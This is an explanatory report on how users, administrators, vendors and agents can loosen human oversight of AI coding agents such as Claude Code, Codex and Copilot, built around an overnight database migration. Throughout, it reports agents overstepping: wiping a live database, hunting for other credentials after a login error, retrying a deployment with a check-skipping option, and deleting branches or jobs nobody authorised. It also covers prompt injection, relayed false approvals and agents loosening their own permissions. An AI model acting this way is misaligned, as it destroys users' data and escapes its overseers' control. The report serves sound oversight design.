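# Who may reduce human oversight of a running AI agent, and how

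## What supervises a running agent, and what counts as reducing it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser, a database or a shell (a text window for giving a computer commands). Most agents work under some human supervision, in which a person approves their actions, watches them work or reviews the result afterwards. An agent's oversight setting is the current set of rules on what a person must approve, watch or review. People can change this setting while the agent is working, and reducing supervision raises the questions of who may do so, how, and with what safeguards.

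### The loop, and where a person can enter it

A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, from start to stop. It runs as a loop, which Anthropic describes in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A person types a request, and the model receives it along with fixed instructions and a list of tools. The model's output may contain a tool call, a structured request to run a particular command or read a particular file. The model cannot run anything itself, so a surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next output from that longer input. The loop ends when an output contains no tool call.

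In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. On the first pass the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second it reads two files. On the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. On the fourth it only reports to the user. Nobody takes part between the request and the report, and a larger job can chain dozens of tool calls in the same way.

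The harness sits between the model's request and its execution, so it can hold a call and show a person an approval prompt. The action goes ahead only if the person says yes. If the person says no, the session continues, and the model receives a rejection message instead of the result. It then typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot continue, so the prompt that follows a refusal deserves a closer look than most. A person can also interrupt without being prompted. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, one key cancels the running command, while a typed correction waits until the running commands finish. The agent can also stop to ask questions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of half a million Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

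### A migration at night

Suppose a company has to move its customer records into a new database structure, a change engineers call a migration. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a traditional migration as a file of database commands that runs in order, with no built-in verification. An engineer starts a coding agent on the job at 10 p.m., when few customers are using the service, and it has to finish by 6 a.m. She has chosen manual approval, so she must approve every command before it runs.

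By 2 a.m. she has said yes to about 150 prompts. The new tables hold half of the customer records, and the company's website is showing a maintenance page. The agent still has to copy the remaining records, compare the old and new ones, switch the website to the new tables and, finally, delete the old tables. She would like to stop answering prompts and go to bed.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, an entry in a public register of AI failures, records a similar case. A developer reported that a coding agent emptied a live database in July 2026 while repairing its structure. The agent ran a planning command and entered the live database's address in the field meant for a disposable scratch copy. The tool wipes the scratch copy at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, so it wiped all 22 tables of the live database. This was a personal project, the story rests on the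 developer's own account, and most of the content was later recovered or could be rebuilt. The command appeared only to plan a change, so a tired person could easily have approved it. Keeping the live database's password from the agent would have been a more reliable protection than human approval.

### Five kinds of supervision

At 2 a.m. the engineer is approving each action before the agent takes it, which takes more of her time as the number of steps grows. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks that came through its public programming interface, and 67% on highly complex ones. (A Claude model did the classifying, so the percentages are estimates.) One likely reason, it suggests, is that approving every step becomes impractical in a long job. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) would reserve confirmation for steps that are irreversible,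 ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that a bottleneck of prompts gives organisations a reason to cut oversight, and proposes that the harness hold back only those actions that depend on the one awaiting a decision. In the migration, the agent could then go on copying other tables while the deletion of an old one waited until morning for the engineer's decision, so she could get some sleep without any check being removed.

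The second kind is watching during the run, which means reading commands and results as they appear, ready to step in. People seem to do little of it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents regularly, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning while it ran. They noticed trouble from rough cues, such as a run taking abnormally long. The researchers suspect this was because the developers handed over small tasks, which finish quickly and are easy to check at the end. The habit would be a poor fit for a larger task, such as a migration that lasts all night.

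Those developers talked about review afterwards more than any other kind of oversight. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system; another, building demos, was content to let the agent "run wild". Review suits code because a person can still reject it before anyone uses it. It suits a live database much less well, since the records are already gone by the time someone reviews the work at 8 a.m. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same point about agents that ask too late, arguing that telling a person about an irreversible action after it has happened notifies them but no longer gives them control over it.

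Stopping an agent requires someone to be paying attention, but experienced users rely on it more than new users do. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of the agent's stretches of work that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though a count of interruptions does not show whether they came at the right moments, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the rest at the outset. Stopping an agent also does not reverse what it has already done. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic warns that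 changes to databases and other remote systems cannot be undone this way.

Isolation, the fifth kind, limits what an action can reach, whether or not anyone has looked at it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of coding agents that run each task in a separate cloud environment with its own copy of the files and a restricted network. For the migration, isolation might mean a rehearsal on a copy of the database, or a database account that can add records but not delete tables. Isolation works equally well at any hour, but it cannot cover the whole job because a migration eventually has to touch the real data.

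### What counts as a reduction

A reduction is a change to the oversight setting after which a person checks fewer of the agent's actions, or checks them later or less closely. Approving one command is not a reduction, because the next command will still produce a prompt. But some products let a person approve a command and reduce oversight with the same answer. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's prompt for a single shell command may include an answer that approves the command and also switches the session to automatic review, which changes how all later commands are handled.

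Widening the agent's access is different from removing human checks. If the engineer gives the agent the password to the billing system, it can do more damage, but every command still waits for her approval. Loosening the agent's isolation also leaves the number of human checks unchanged. But each kind of change makes the other more dangerous. Access limits how much an unchecked action can destroy, so a reduction in oversight that was reasonable with a restricted database account may be reckless with a full one. Somebody who approves the two changes on separate occasions may never consider them together.

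The definition counts only human checks. Handing approvals to a reviewer model, a second AI model that approves or blocks actions in a person's place, is therefore a reduction even if the model checks actions more carefully than the person would. A reduction in this sense does not always make the work more dangerous.

Some reductions in oversight are made openly. When an engineer switches the session to another permission mode (a named oversight setting in the product), the screen shows the new mode, so a colleague can see it.

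Other reductions are partial. If she adds a standing permission, which approves a whole class of future actions, everything outside that class still needs her approval. How much oversight she gives up depends on how broadly she defines the class. Madden, whose post promotes a new version of the database tool Prisma, contrasts older tools, whose override accepted any data loss a command might cause, with the new version, where consent covers only the destructive operations listed in the current plan. By the same logic, a standing permission for "database commands" covers deleting the old tables at the end of the night, while one for "adding records to the new tables" does not.

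Oversight can also be reduced without any announcement. The engineer keeps pressing yes but no longer reads the prompts. No setting has changed, and the log contains 40 more approvals that look just like the first 150. This counts as a reduction only if "the rules in force" are what people actually do, not what a configuration file contains. That seems the right reading, since otherwise a session whose reviewer has stopped reading would count as fully supervised. One cause is approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as prompts multiply. Another is misplaced trust in a summary. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers who reviewed an agent's work by treating its plan as a faithful account of what it had then done.

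### Who could loosen the supervision

For the migration there are six candidates.

- The vendor, which makes the agent product, chooses the setting in which sessions start. In February 2026 Claude Code's default was manual approval of each action. By November, Anthropic had made automatic review by a second model the default for sessions that a user starts in a terminal.
- The administrator, who sets rules for all of the company's users, could allow a permission mode that the company used to forbid.
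- The operator, the company or person that deploys the agent and configures it for others, could build in fewer points at which it must wait for approval. Here the same team may well be both operator and administrator.
- The user, who gives the agent its task and answers its prompts, is the engineer. She could switch modes, add a standing permission or just stop reading.
- An automatic rule, a program that relaxes or restores supervision when its measurements cross a threshold, might drop the prompts for copying after 100 approvals in a row.
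- The agent itself could propose that it finish the copying without asking.

These parties do not have equal authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) arranges authority in five layers, from the human user through the operator to the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools. In a well-built system, each layer passes on no more authority than it holds. An operator's policy can forbid what a user requests, and the agent's proposals have no authority until something above the agent has checked them. Under this arrangement, the agent may suggest a reduction in oversight but cannot authorize one. The five layers omit the vendor, which is a gap because the vendor's default determines how a session is supervised when nobody has chosen another setting.

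### Why the middle of a task is different

The engineer could have chosen looser supervision at 10 p.m. One reason the same choice is more worrying at 2 a.m. is that the work is half done. At the start, she could have declined to run the agent under loose supervision and lost only time. By 2 a.m., the records are split between two places and the website is down, so if she refuses to reduce supervision, she either goes without sleep or leaves the service closed in the morning. She also wants to go to bed, and because she handles manual approval, she is both requesting the reduction and deciding whether to allow it.

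The model's input has also changed since 10 p.m., when it came from the engineer, her company and the vendor. The agent may since have read customer records, including notes that strangers typed into a contact form. The programmer Simon Willison worries about accidental damage by agents, such as clearing a live database, but he worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Surapani and colleagues trace the problem to the tools, since the agent both acts on each tool and takes in unvetted text from it. If the agent proposes at 2 a.m. to continue without prompts, the idea may have come from the data it read.

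When a session's text nears the limit of what the model can take in, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness supplies again with every request. If the engineer only typed "delete nothing until I have compared the counts" into the session at 10 p.m., that instruction could be gone by the time she stops checking commands herself.

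The later decision does have more evidence behind it. By 2 a.m. she has seen this agent carry out 150 commands on this database, and at 10 p.m. she had seen none. How useful that record is depends on how closely the remaining commands resemble the earlier ones. The rest of the copying is similar, but deleting the old tables is not. A clean record will rarely be good evidence about irreversible steps like that deletion, because they are so uncommon. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample to be irreversible.

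## Who holds the authority to change the setting

Even when the engineer is working alone at 2 a.m., the vendor, her company's administrator or colleagues who put settings into the project folder may already have limited what she can change. Each agent product has its own rules for whose choice takes precedence.

### Which settings win in Claude Code

Claude Code reads settings from several places. When two of them give different values for the same setting, the value from the higher level applies. Anthropic ranks the levels in this order:

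1. managed settings, which an administrator deploys across an organisation
2. settings that the user supplies at launch, for one session only
3. the user's private settings for one project
4. the shared settings that a team stores with a project's code
5. the user's own settings for all projects

Anthropic's built-in default applies only when nobody has chosen a mode. But outside this ranking, Anthropic also decides which values each level may set and can turn off auto mode (Claude Code's name for automatic review) from its own servers.

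A project's shared file outranks the user's own preferences. This makes sense for conventions a whole team should follow, but it is risky for supervision because developers often download projects written by strangers. Anthropic therefore bars files inside a project from selecting auto mode or bypass mode, which runs nearly every action without a prompt or a reviewer. Before version 2.1.257, a project file could select bypass mode. A project file can still select a mode in which the agent edits and deletes files in the project folder without asking.

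A user who has chosen manual approval for all her projects could still end up in auto mode if a project file requests it. Claude Code ignores the request, but according to Anthropic it then uses the built-in default instead of the user's preference, and in a terminal that default is now auto mode. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice describes such sessions starting in manual approval, so the behaviour may have differed between versions.

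For standing permissions, Claude Code instead combines the lists from all levels, unless the administrator has decided that only the managed list counts. It then checks them in a fixed order. Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents on the same software gives this order as prohibitions, rules that force a prompt, the permission mode, and finally standing permissions. A prohibited command therefore stays blocked even in bypass mode. However, a script that the agent runs can still write to a folder that a rule protects, and preventing this requires isolation by the operating system.

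Prohibitions and forced prompts in a project's shared file take effect immediately, but the file's standing permissions take effect only after the user confirms that she trusts the folder.

### Switching at launch and in mid-session

Within these limits, users can change modes at any time. A keyboard shortcut cycles through the available modes, including auto mode, without asking for confirmation. Bypass mode appears only if the user enabled it when they started the session. The first time, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. If they decline, the program closes. If they accept, later sessions normally skip the dialog.

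The engineer chose manual approval at 10 p.m. and did not enable bypass mode. At 2 a.m. she can switch to auto mode, but she would have to end the session and start another to use bypass mode. Having to restart forces a deliberate decision and prevents an absent-minded key press from removing nearly every check at once. It is still a weak barrier, because she is free to restart, and a developer who enables bypass mode at every launch, just in case, can switch to it at any time during the night.

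Even in bypass mode, a prompt normally appears before the agent deletes certain critical folders, such as the user's home directory. Since version 2.1.311, a user has been able to turn off that prompt too, but only when launching the program, not through a settings file.

Operators who build their own agents with Anthropic's tools can change the mode from their own code while a session runs. They can switch a session that began in planning mode to bypass mode only if they allowed for this at the start. The main agent can hand parts of its work to sub-agents, which generally inherit its mode. But if the main agent is under manual approval, its sub-agents run in whatever mode the developer gave them, except bypass mode, so a sub-agent can have looser supervision than the agent that started it. This is in tension with the principle from Surapani and colleagues that no layer should pass on more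 authority than it holds, although the developer grants the extra freedom, not the main agent.

### What an administrator can forbid

When an administrator only sets a default mode, users can still change it. In Anthropic's configuration for organisations covered by HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sessions start in manual approval, but users can switch to auto mode, and bypass mode remains available. To remove a mode, the administrator has to forbid it in the managed settings. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, only Owners and Primary Owners can edit those settings in the company's online console.

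Before version 2.1.251, a session already in auto mode when such a ban arrived stayed in that mode until the session ended. Anthropic changed this, and a running session now leaves auto mode and shows a notice when the ban reaches it.

Suppose the company's security team discovers at 1 a.m. that the reviewer model has been approving commands it should block. Under the old behaviour, a ban would have applied only to sessions started afterwards, so the migration would have continued in auto mode until 6 a.m. and could have done damage for five more hours. The security team most needs to reach the sessions that are already running, and some developers leave theirs open for weeks.

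A running session may still keep auto mode for most of an hour after the ban, because Claude Code fetches settings from the console only when it starts and then once an hour. Anthropic's *Managed settings* adds that long-lived sessions can lag behind. An administrator can require a minimum version, but this only stops older versions from starting. A session opened before version 2.1.251 would presumably keep behaving the old way.

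If the program cannot fetch the console's settings at startup, it normally uses the last copy it received. If it has never received one, it runs without the console's restrictions, but any policy stored on the machine still applies.

An administrator can also loosen supervision by accident. A company may deliver managed settings through both the online console and a file on each laptop. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others. If the IT department lists prohibited commands in the laptop file and a colleague later uses the console to set something unrelated, the prohibitions lapse because the console ranks higher. Claude Code gives no warning, though its status screen lists the sources it skipped. An administrator can avoid this by choosing to merge the sources, which applies the strictest value of each lock.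 Merging seems the better default for anything that restricts an agent, but Anthropic has made it optional, partly because it also brings in standing permissions from the lower-ranked source.

### Copilot and Codex

GitHub added a similar lock to Copilot, its coding assistant, in June 2026. According to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, administrators can stop Copilot from skipping approval prompts in its command-line program and in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The lock covers people whose licence comes through the company's enterprise account. GitHub did not say whether it affects sessions already running.

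By November, VS Code had three permission levels for Copilot: manual, assisted (a model judges each action and passes doubtful ones to the user) and "Allow all". According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, users can change level at any time. If their organisation sets a default, they can still choose any other level it permits. Forbidden levels stay visible in the menu but users cannot select them, so they can tell that a policy is the reason.

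Two features complicate this. VS Code can run an agent in a worktree, a separate working copy of the project, and those sessions always use "Allow all". The separate copy protects the original files but would not protect the engineer's live database, and Microsoft does not explain what happens to these sessions when an organisation forbids "Allow all". Copilot also has rules for individual commands. A rule that requires approval normally outranks one that grants it, but Copilot may approve read-only or sandboxed commands before checking the rules, so those commands can run without a prompt even when a rule requires one.

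OpenAI's *Managed configuration* for its coding agent, Codex, draws the clearest distinction between managed defaults, which users can change during a session, and requirements, which they cannot override. Codex restores the defaults at the next launch. If a user picks a value that conflicts with a requirement, Codex substitutes a permitted one and notifies the user. Administrators can use requirements to prevent Codex from running without approvals or to require automatic review. Requirements can also include rules that forbid particular commands or force a prompt before they run, but these rules cannot grant permission.

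Codex handles several sources of policy better than Claude Code does by default, because a lower-ranked source can still set any requirement that the higher ones leave unset. The exception is policies for groups of users. A user in two groups gets only the first matching policy, so restrictions that appear only in the second do not apply to her.

OpenAI's account is less clear about running sessions. OpenAI tells administrators that new cloud requirements apply immediately, but it also says Codex checks for them when a user starts the program and uses a stored copy if that copy is still valid. If Codex has no valid copy and cannot fetch a new one, it continues without the cloud requirements. Policies sent through a company's device-management system take effect at the next launch.

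Users can switch between permitted settings while they work (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). Project files take effect only after the user trusts the project (OpenAI, *Configuration Reference*). Internally, OpenAI (2026) requires Codex to run inside a sandbox. Employees can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

| Who | Claude Code | Copilot in VS Code | Codex |
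|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's default | Auto mode in a terminal | Manual permissions | Sandbox, with a prompt before leaving it |
| Administrator | Can permit or forbid auto and bypass modes | Can permit or forbid levels | Can limit approval policies, reviewers and sandboxes |
| User at launch | Any permitted mode | Any permitted level | Any permitted setting |
| User in mid-session | Any permitted mode, but bypass only if enabled at launch | Any permitted level | Any permitted setting |
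| Project file | Unprompted file edits; standing permissions once the user trusts the folder | Cannot add terminal or web approvals to Copilot sessions | Project settings once the user trusts the project |
| New ban during a session | Ends auto mode when it arrives | Not specified | Next launch for device policies; unclear for cloud policies |

### Why loosening should need more authority than tightening

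These products are mostly designed to make supervision easier to tighten than to loosen. For example, Claude Code applies prohibitions from a stranger's project file immediately, but applies standing permissions from that file only after the user has trusted it.

Anthropic applies the same principle to the model itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude. It ranks three parties by how much the model should generally trust them: Anthropic, then operators, then users. An operator can let users change the model's behaviour, but cannot give them more than operator-level trust. Anthropic also wants the model to be more cautious about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions that restrict it. This is the January 2026 text, which no later version appears to have replaced. The online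 edition still opened with the same preface in late November.

A model should be more wary of requests for less caution than of requests for more, mainly because requests can be forged. Suppose a user's message contains an unverified passage that claims to come from the operator. The model should give the passage no more weight than a request from the user if it asks for less caution. When the passage asks for more caution, its source hardly matters, because the model would accept that request from the user anyway. Askell and colleagues give the example of an operator who permits swearing. If an unverified passage then tells the model not to swear, the model can comply.

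The same argument applies to the migration. The agent may read a customer's note telling it to ask before every deletion, or one telling it to stop asking. Askell and colleagues would have the model treat either note as information, not as a command. But wrongly obeying the first would give the engineer some unnecessary prompts, while she could lose the records if the agent wrongly obeyed the second.

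In auto mode, a user's message has to be much more specific to approve a dangerous action than to restrict the agent. If the engineer writes "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer model blocks deployments until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. To approve a dangerous action, she must name the action and what makes it dangerous, and her approval normally covers only that action.

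OpenAI ranks instructions to its models in a comparable way. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives each instruction a level of authority and describes a small set of hard rules that neither developers nor users can override.

All of this concerns how a model should respond to instructions, but training does not guarantee that it will respond that way. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match their constitution. The harness enforces a ban in the managed settings whether or not the model cooperates. The constitution is therefore better evidence of the reasoning behind the principle than of its enforcement.

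### What a wrongly blocked user loses

Askell and colleagues want the model to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to stop, even if it disagrees, because stopping is rarely harmful. A half-finished migration is one of the exceptions. Suppose the engineer switches to auto mode and goes to bed, and the administrator bans that mode an hour later. If the session goes back to manual approval, the next command that needs her consent waits until she wakes, and the website stays down. The ban might still be right, since a morning without the website is better than losing the customer records. But the administrator may not know that a migration is under way, and so would make that choice without realising it.

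If she is awake, the ban hinders her less, because she can keep approving commands by hand, as she has since 10 p.m. To have the ban lifted, she would need to wake an Owner, and the change could then take up to an hour to reach her session, so an Owner who acts at 2:30 might not help her until 3:30. Meanwhile, she would be answering prompts when she is least able to read them properly, so a rule that looks stricter could make supervision worse.

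Some restrictions block far more than they need to. An administrator can stop Claude Code from starting unless it has fetched the latest policy. This prevents it from running without that policy after a failed fetch, but nobody covered by the rule can start it when Anthropic's server is unreachable. In VS Code, the Claude and Codex agents become unavailable whenever Copilot's enterprise-managed settings apply, even to developers who have done nothing risky. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and the same is true of restrictions that stop people from using an agent.

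The principle still holds despite these costs, because a delay is usually easier to repair than a deleted database. But the costs suggest a company should decide in advance who can lift a restriction at night. It can also avoid blocking everyone because of a few people by setting different policies for different groups, which Anthropic's Enterprise plan and Codex both let administrators do. The team that runs migrations, for example, could have its own rules.

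### When user and administrator are the same person

A developer who works alone holds every role except the vendor's. Askell and colleagues write that the operator and the user can be the same person, and that the model should respond to the role that person has in the conversation. Responsibility is easy to assign in this case because the developer takes on responsibility for appropriate use as an operator, by accepting Anthropic's usage policies, and is also asked to accept responsibility as a user, in the dialog for bypass mode.

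She has no one to give her a second opinion. The dialog is a poor substitute, because she may have accepted it months ago for a toy project and will not see it again before she runs an agent on a live database. Her own restrictions still help somewhat, because one she set at 10 p.m. takes effort to remove at 2 a.m.

The combination is more troubling in a company, where it can be hard to notice. An engineer who is also an Owner can lift a ban on auto mode to finish her own migration, which also lifts it for everyone else unless the company has separate policies for each group. She is accountable for that decision, but her employer also bears some responsibility for giving one person both roles, apart from any legal duties it has.

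A company may have difficulty finding out afterwards who changed which setting. Claude Code can run a company's script whenever it detects a change to a settings file, so the company could keep a log. But the script does not run for managed settings that arrive from the online console or through device management, so the log would miss the changes that affect the most people.

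## When the agent asks for less supervision

An agent is not supposed to change its own oversight setting, but it can ask for an exception when a rule blocks it. Most such requests concern a single action. The resulting approval can cover much more, either because the product offers a broader approval option or because a reviewer model reads broader approval into what the person typed.

### From a boundary to an answer

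OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to automatic approval in Codex, describes how the agent requests permission to act outside its sandbox. The sandbox limits which files Codex can change and which network addresses it can reach, and Codex needs no approval to act within those limits. Suppose the engineer is running her migration in Codex, and the next command needs a connection that the sandbox blocks. The agent asks for approval of that particular command. The engineer decides, unless she or her administrator has handed such decisions to a reviewer model. If the command is approved, the agent runs it and carries on. If the reviewer model refuses, Codex gives the agent the reasons and tells it not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must then find a materially safer way or stop and ask the engineer.

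She can overrule the reviewer model, but her approval covers only the exact action it refused, for one retry in the same context. The retry goes back to the reviewer model, which can refuse again if the company's policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action.

Codex needs the instruction about workarounds because an agent that meets a boundary does not always ask for permission to cross it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. In another, a safety check stopped an agent from deploying some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. When an agent asks for less supervision, the person deciding can at least see the request, which is a reason not to make asking too difficult.

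### Narrow questions with broad answers

When Claude Code asks about a harmless batch of copying, one of the answers it offers may be to switch to auto mode. If the engineer picks that answer, her choice also determines who will check the deletion of the old tables four hours later. Anthropic adds that auto mode nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping for clarifying questions, so she would lose some of its questions as well as most of the prompts.

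The suggestion to reduce supervision comes from Anthropic, which wrote the extra answer into the prompt. The model only produced a command. The user sees the suggestion just when she is being interrupted and would most like the interruptions to end. Anthropic leaves the option out when one of the user's own rules forced the prompt, because auto mode would still show that prompt. An engineer who has written such a rule for deletions therefore keeps that check even if she accepts the switch at another prompt.

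Similarly, approving a plan sets the mode in which the agent carries it out. In planning mode, the agent investigates the job and writes a proposal without editing the project. The user can then approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to planning. If the user enabled bypass mode at launch, the first option switches the session to bypass mode instead, with no further prompts. The user can also approve a plan by accident, because the keyboard shortcut that normally changes modes approves the plan while the approval prompt is open.

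One reason to combine the two decisions here is that someone who has just read a plan for the whole job is better placed to choose a level of supervision than she was at launch. But the new mode isn't limited to the plan she approved. It applies to everything the agent does next, including whatever it does if the plan fails.

| Prompt in Claude Code | Broad answer available | What the answer covers |
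|---|---|---|
| One shell command | Yes, and switch to auto mode | That command, and the mode for all later actions until someone changes it |
| A finished plan | Yes, and use auto mode | The plan, and the mode for all later actions until someone changes it |
| An edit in the agent's settings folder | Yes, for this session | Every edit in that folder until the session ends |
| The first file read outside the project, in auto mode | Yes, and keep allowing such reads | All such reads, with no repeat of the prompt |

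The prompt about reading files is the best designed of these. The user can answer yes or no, either for this one read or from now on, so permanently tightening the setting is as easy as loosening it. The prompt for a shell command offers a broad yes without an equally broad no.

### What a yes covers

In manual approval, telling the agent "go on without asking" has no effect, because the harness controls when prompts appear. The user's messages do matter in auto mode, where the reviewer model uses them to determine what the user has allowed.

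Auto mode blocks migrations of live systems by default, so the engineer can't leave the migration to run overnight just by switching modes. She also has to say what the agent may do. Anthropic's example of an approval that fails is "you can force-push", which doesn't specify the branch (a separate line of work within the project). A force push overwrites the shared history of a project's code. By the same standard, "go ahead with the database" should not clear the deletion of the old tables, while a message naming the tables and the server might clear it once. If she wants an approval to keep applying, she can say so. Some blocks remain whatever she types, and for those she has to leave auto mode and answer a prompt herself.

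This much detail is needed because a vague request leaves the dangerous choices to the agent. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Under the reviewer model's instructions, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an order to fix it.

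The rule is sound, but it is hard for the reviewer model to apply. Anthropic tested the model on 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped, and it let through about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, either because the user had approved a similar action earlier or because of a loose phrase like "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change). Nine misses is a small number to generalise from, but Anthropic also tried rewording the instructions and found no change that did more good than harm, which suggests that consent itself is hard to judge.

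OpenAI has a comparable rule in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. It revised the document on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model may raise considerations that might change a user's mind, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. An agent that is confident the engineer would agree to the deletion still has to ask her.

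The same revision lets users explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. Mowshowitz was sorry to see the rule demoted, but he also reports an AI model's assessment that little changes in practice, given what users could already do.

### Limits that disappear from the conversation

In auto mode, the engineer's instruction to "delete nothing until I have compared the counts" would stay in force until she lifted it, because otherwise the agent would be deciding whether its own restriction had expired.

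But Claude Code does not store the limit as a rule. The reviewer model has to find it in the conversation before each decision, and Anthropic warns that compressing the conversation can remove it. The agent can lose an early instruction the same way, so both could lose the limit at once.

Approvals presumably fade in the same way, but losing one does less harm than losing a limit. The reviewer model blocks something the engineer had allowed and she has to repeat herself, whereas if a limit disappears, the agent may do something she had forbidden. It could be worse still to lose a limit but keep the approval it qualified. Suppose that at 10 p.m. she described the job, including the deletion of the old tables, which she named, and then added her condition in a second message. If only the second message is lost, the first looks like a specific approval of the deletion.

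Anthropic advises users who want a firm guarantee to write a prohibition into the settings, where compression cannot remove it. A prohibition is blunter than her instruction because it cannot include the condition "until I have compared the counts". A rule that requires her approval for deletions is closer to what she meant. But such rules match commands as written, so they could miss a deletion inside a script.

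### When nobody answers

A request that arrives at 3 a.m. may get no reply. Under manual approval, the prompt stays open until someone answers, which protects the records but is bad for the website.

In Claude Code's auto and bypass modes, the terminal prompt that appears before the agent deletes a critical folder has a two-minute countdown. If the user does nothing, the harness blocks the command and gives the agent instructions for what to do instead, so the rest of the work can continue. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three of these prompts expire unanswered, the harness blocks further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. The countdown would not protect the engineer's tables, because it applies to commands that delete folders and files, not to database commands.

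Claude Code treats silence as refusal in other places too. When a company's own program runs the agent with nobody at the screen and no mode chosen, the harness refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance. Treating silence as approval would make no sense for dangerous actions, because the agent would gain authority whenever its supervisor stopped watching. But refusal by default gives the person planning an overnight run a reason to approve more beforehand than the job is likely to need, because she knows that any request she didn't anticipate will fail.

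In Codex, a time-out means the reviewer model failed to answer in time. OpenAI treats this separately from a refusal and has Codex tell the agent that a time-out alone does not prove an action unsafe. The message is accurate, but it might encourage the agent to try again by another route, since the instruction against workarounds comes with refusals.

### Approval that arrives through another agent

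The main agent may give part of the migration to a sub-agent with the message "the user has approved deleting the old tables". The user may have approved this, but the sub-agent has no evidence of it beyond the main agent's message.

Askell and colleagues say that when one Claude model directs others, it acts as their operator or user, so they should give its instructions weight. The directing model should treat what they send back as information, and need not obey any instructions in it. A false report of approval is therefore more dangerous when it comes from the directing model than when it comes from the models it directs. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that systems of several agents raise unusual difficulties, and they expect to provide more detailed guidance. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, complains that the constitution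 does not really consider communication between agents.

Under a principle from Surapani and colleagues, every action should be traceable to a person and stay within what that person delegated. If the engineer never approved the deletion, the main agent has no approval to pass on, even if it confidently says she did. A relayed approval is best treated as a report that she approved, which the harness or a person can check against what she typed.

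Auto mode makes roughly this kind of check. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so every task looks fully authorised. The reviewer model therefore examines the task before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words, and can refuse it. It then checks the sub-agent's actions by the same rules as the main agent's, ignoring any looser mode that a developer chose for the sub-agent. It does a last review when the sub-agent returns its work, in case the sub-agent was hijacked by something it read. This review can only attach a warning to the results, and any harm outside the session has already happened by then.

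The reviewer model in Claude Code also never receives the agent's own prose or the text that tools return. The agent therefore cannot influence it by claiming that "the user implicitly approved it earlier". A manager's genuine approval in a ticket that the agent has read would presumably have no effect until the engineer repeated it herself. This restriction seems worthwhile, because anyone able to write in the ticket could fake the approval. OpenAI's reviewer model does receive tool results and the agent's visible messages, which gives it more context but leaves it more exposed to such claims.

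Agents could also use each other to escape supervision without claiming to have approval. A session under manual approval might send a dangerous task to another session in bypass mode. By default, Claude Code holds messages to a session in bypass mode until the user approves them, unless the sending session is in bypass mode too. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's revised Model Spec tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

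### Why agents may not loosen their own settings

If an agent could edit the file that lists which actions need approval, every other check would depend on the agent choosing not to remove it. After one successful edit, the agent would no longer have to request approval. The edit could also outlast the session and apply to work that somebody else starts next week. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page would have good reason to target that file first.

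In Claude Code, a standing permission to edit files does not cover the tool's own settings files, even if the permission names their folder. In manual approval, the user gets a prompt for the edit. In auto mode, the edit goes to the reviewer model, whose rules Anthropic wrote to block changes to the agent's own permissions. These settings files include the machine's stored copy of the company's managed settings.

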